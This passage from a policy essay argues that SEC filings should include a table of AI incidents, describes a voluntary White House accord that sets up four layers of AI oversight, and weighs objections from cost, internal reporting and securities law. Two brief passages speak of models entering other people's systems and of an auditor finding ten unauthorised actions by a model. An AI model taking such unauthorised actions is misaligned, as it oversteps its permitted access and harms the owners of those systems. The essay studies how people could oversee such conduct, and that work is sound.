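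The third possibility is already under way. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. One aim is to stop models from entering other people's systems in unintended ways.

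The companies later agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum standards for their controls, and to aim for a board committee meeting, by 31 January 2027. These commitments are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

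None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, but an auditor could still improve the filings indirectly. If it tells a board committee about ten unauthorised actions by a model, the directors who sign the next 10-K will know about them, and the company will find it harder to defend a warning that such actions "could" occur. Auditors could do more if they checked a published table, as financial auditors check a company's accounts. They would need access to the developer's logs and some protection against being dismissed for finding too many problems.

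### What are the objections?

The new heading would add little cost for most companies, which would write "not applicable" under it, as Meta can under the mine safety heading. The cost would be higher for companies that use AI throughout their business and don't record its errors. A hospital chain, for example, might have to build a logging system before it could fill in the table. The SEC could limit the cost by starting with AI developers and with uses that can injure people.

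A greater danger is that public counts would discourage people from reporting problems inside the company. An engineer who knows that each report will raise a figure in the 10-K may decide not to record a near miss, and a manager may agree. The regulatory review *AI incident reporting* notes that people credit the success of aviation's near-miss system to the protection it gives those who report. The best compromise is probably to leave near misses out of the public table and send them in confidence to a neutral body, as pilots do. The filings would then contain almost no near misses, but they record very few now.

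Opponents can also say that securities law exists to protect investors, and that Congress should regulate AI safety directly if it wants safer AI. This objection has some history. Dodd-Frank also made companies disclose whether their products contained conflict minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that forcing them to say their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their freedom of speech. A table of dated events would be easier to defend than such a compulsory label.

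Mining companies' share prices fell further when a safety order appeared in a filing, so investors evidently cared about it. But the disclosures had a particularly strong effect on funds dedicated to socially responsible investing, whose managers may have been acting on more than the expected profit. Congress also created the mine-safety disclosure duty, rather than the SEC deciding that investors needed it. The SEC is now trying to cut disclosure that has little financial effect, so an AI incident table would almost certainly need an act of Congress too.
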